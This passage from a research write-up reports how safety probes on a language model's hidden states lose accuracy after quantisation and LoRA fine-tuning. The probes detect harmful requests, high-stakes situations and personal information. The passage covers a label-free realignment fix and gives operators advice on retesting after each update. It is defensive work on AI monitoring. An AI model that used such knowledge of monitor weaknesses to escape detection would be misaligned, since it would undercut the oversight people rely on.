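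Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, caused drops that large in 43% of tests. When Duan fine-tuned a quantised model, the share was 54%. In about one in seven fine-tuning tests, AUROC ended below 0.70, where Duan considers a probe unusable.

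The next table covers all the updates together. Recall is at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| What the probe detects | Tests with a large drop in AUROC | Median change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Personal information | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| "Refusal-compliance" | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

For harmful requests, recall fell by 10 points even though the median AUROC fell by only 0.024. The last probe was stable, but this is weak evidence that a probe for refusal would survive an update. Despite the probe's name, its labels separate XSTest's unsafe questions from harmless lookalikes and don't record whether the model refused.

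Probes that read the response may degrade faster than probes that read the prompt. In a small check with 12 comparisons, their AUROC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for the prompt probes.

The information was usually still there. Retraining on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the loss. A repair without new labels often worked too. Duan ran the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts, fitted a matrix A that maps the new states onto the old ones, and gave the result to the old probe:

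p = σ(w · Ah_new + b)

In a targeted test, this method repaired all 111 cases that needed it, where a repair meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC. The harmfulness probes returned to about their original accuracy. The method needs a copy of the old model, and Duan tested it only on updates that kept the same architecture, so it may not help with a new generation of models.

Evidence from a coding task is less encouraging about retraining probes. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a model through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for solving programming problems. Their probe identified which item the prompt had paired with a given name, rather than detecting harm. The accuracy of a probe trained on the starting model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Retraining the probe at each checkpoint avoided only about half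 of that loss, with accuracy falling to 0.792.

An operator should keep a fixed set of labelled prompts and rerun it after every update, measuring recall and false alarms at the threshold in use. The full test is needed after fine-tuning, though a quick check may be enough after quantisation. If the probe has deteriorated, the operator can try realigning it first and retrain it if that fails. Duan did not test steering vectors, but they depend on the same hidden states as the probe, so an update could weaken them or change their side effects. The operator should therefore repeat the steering tests too, with the gate forced open, before the updated model goes live.
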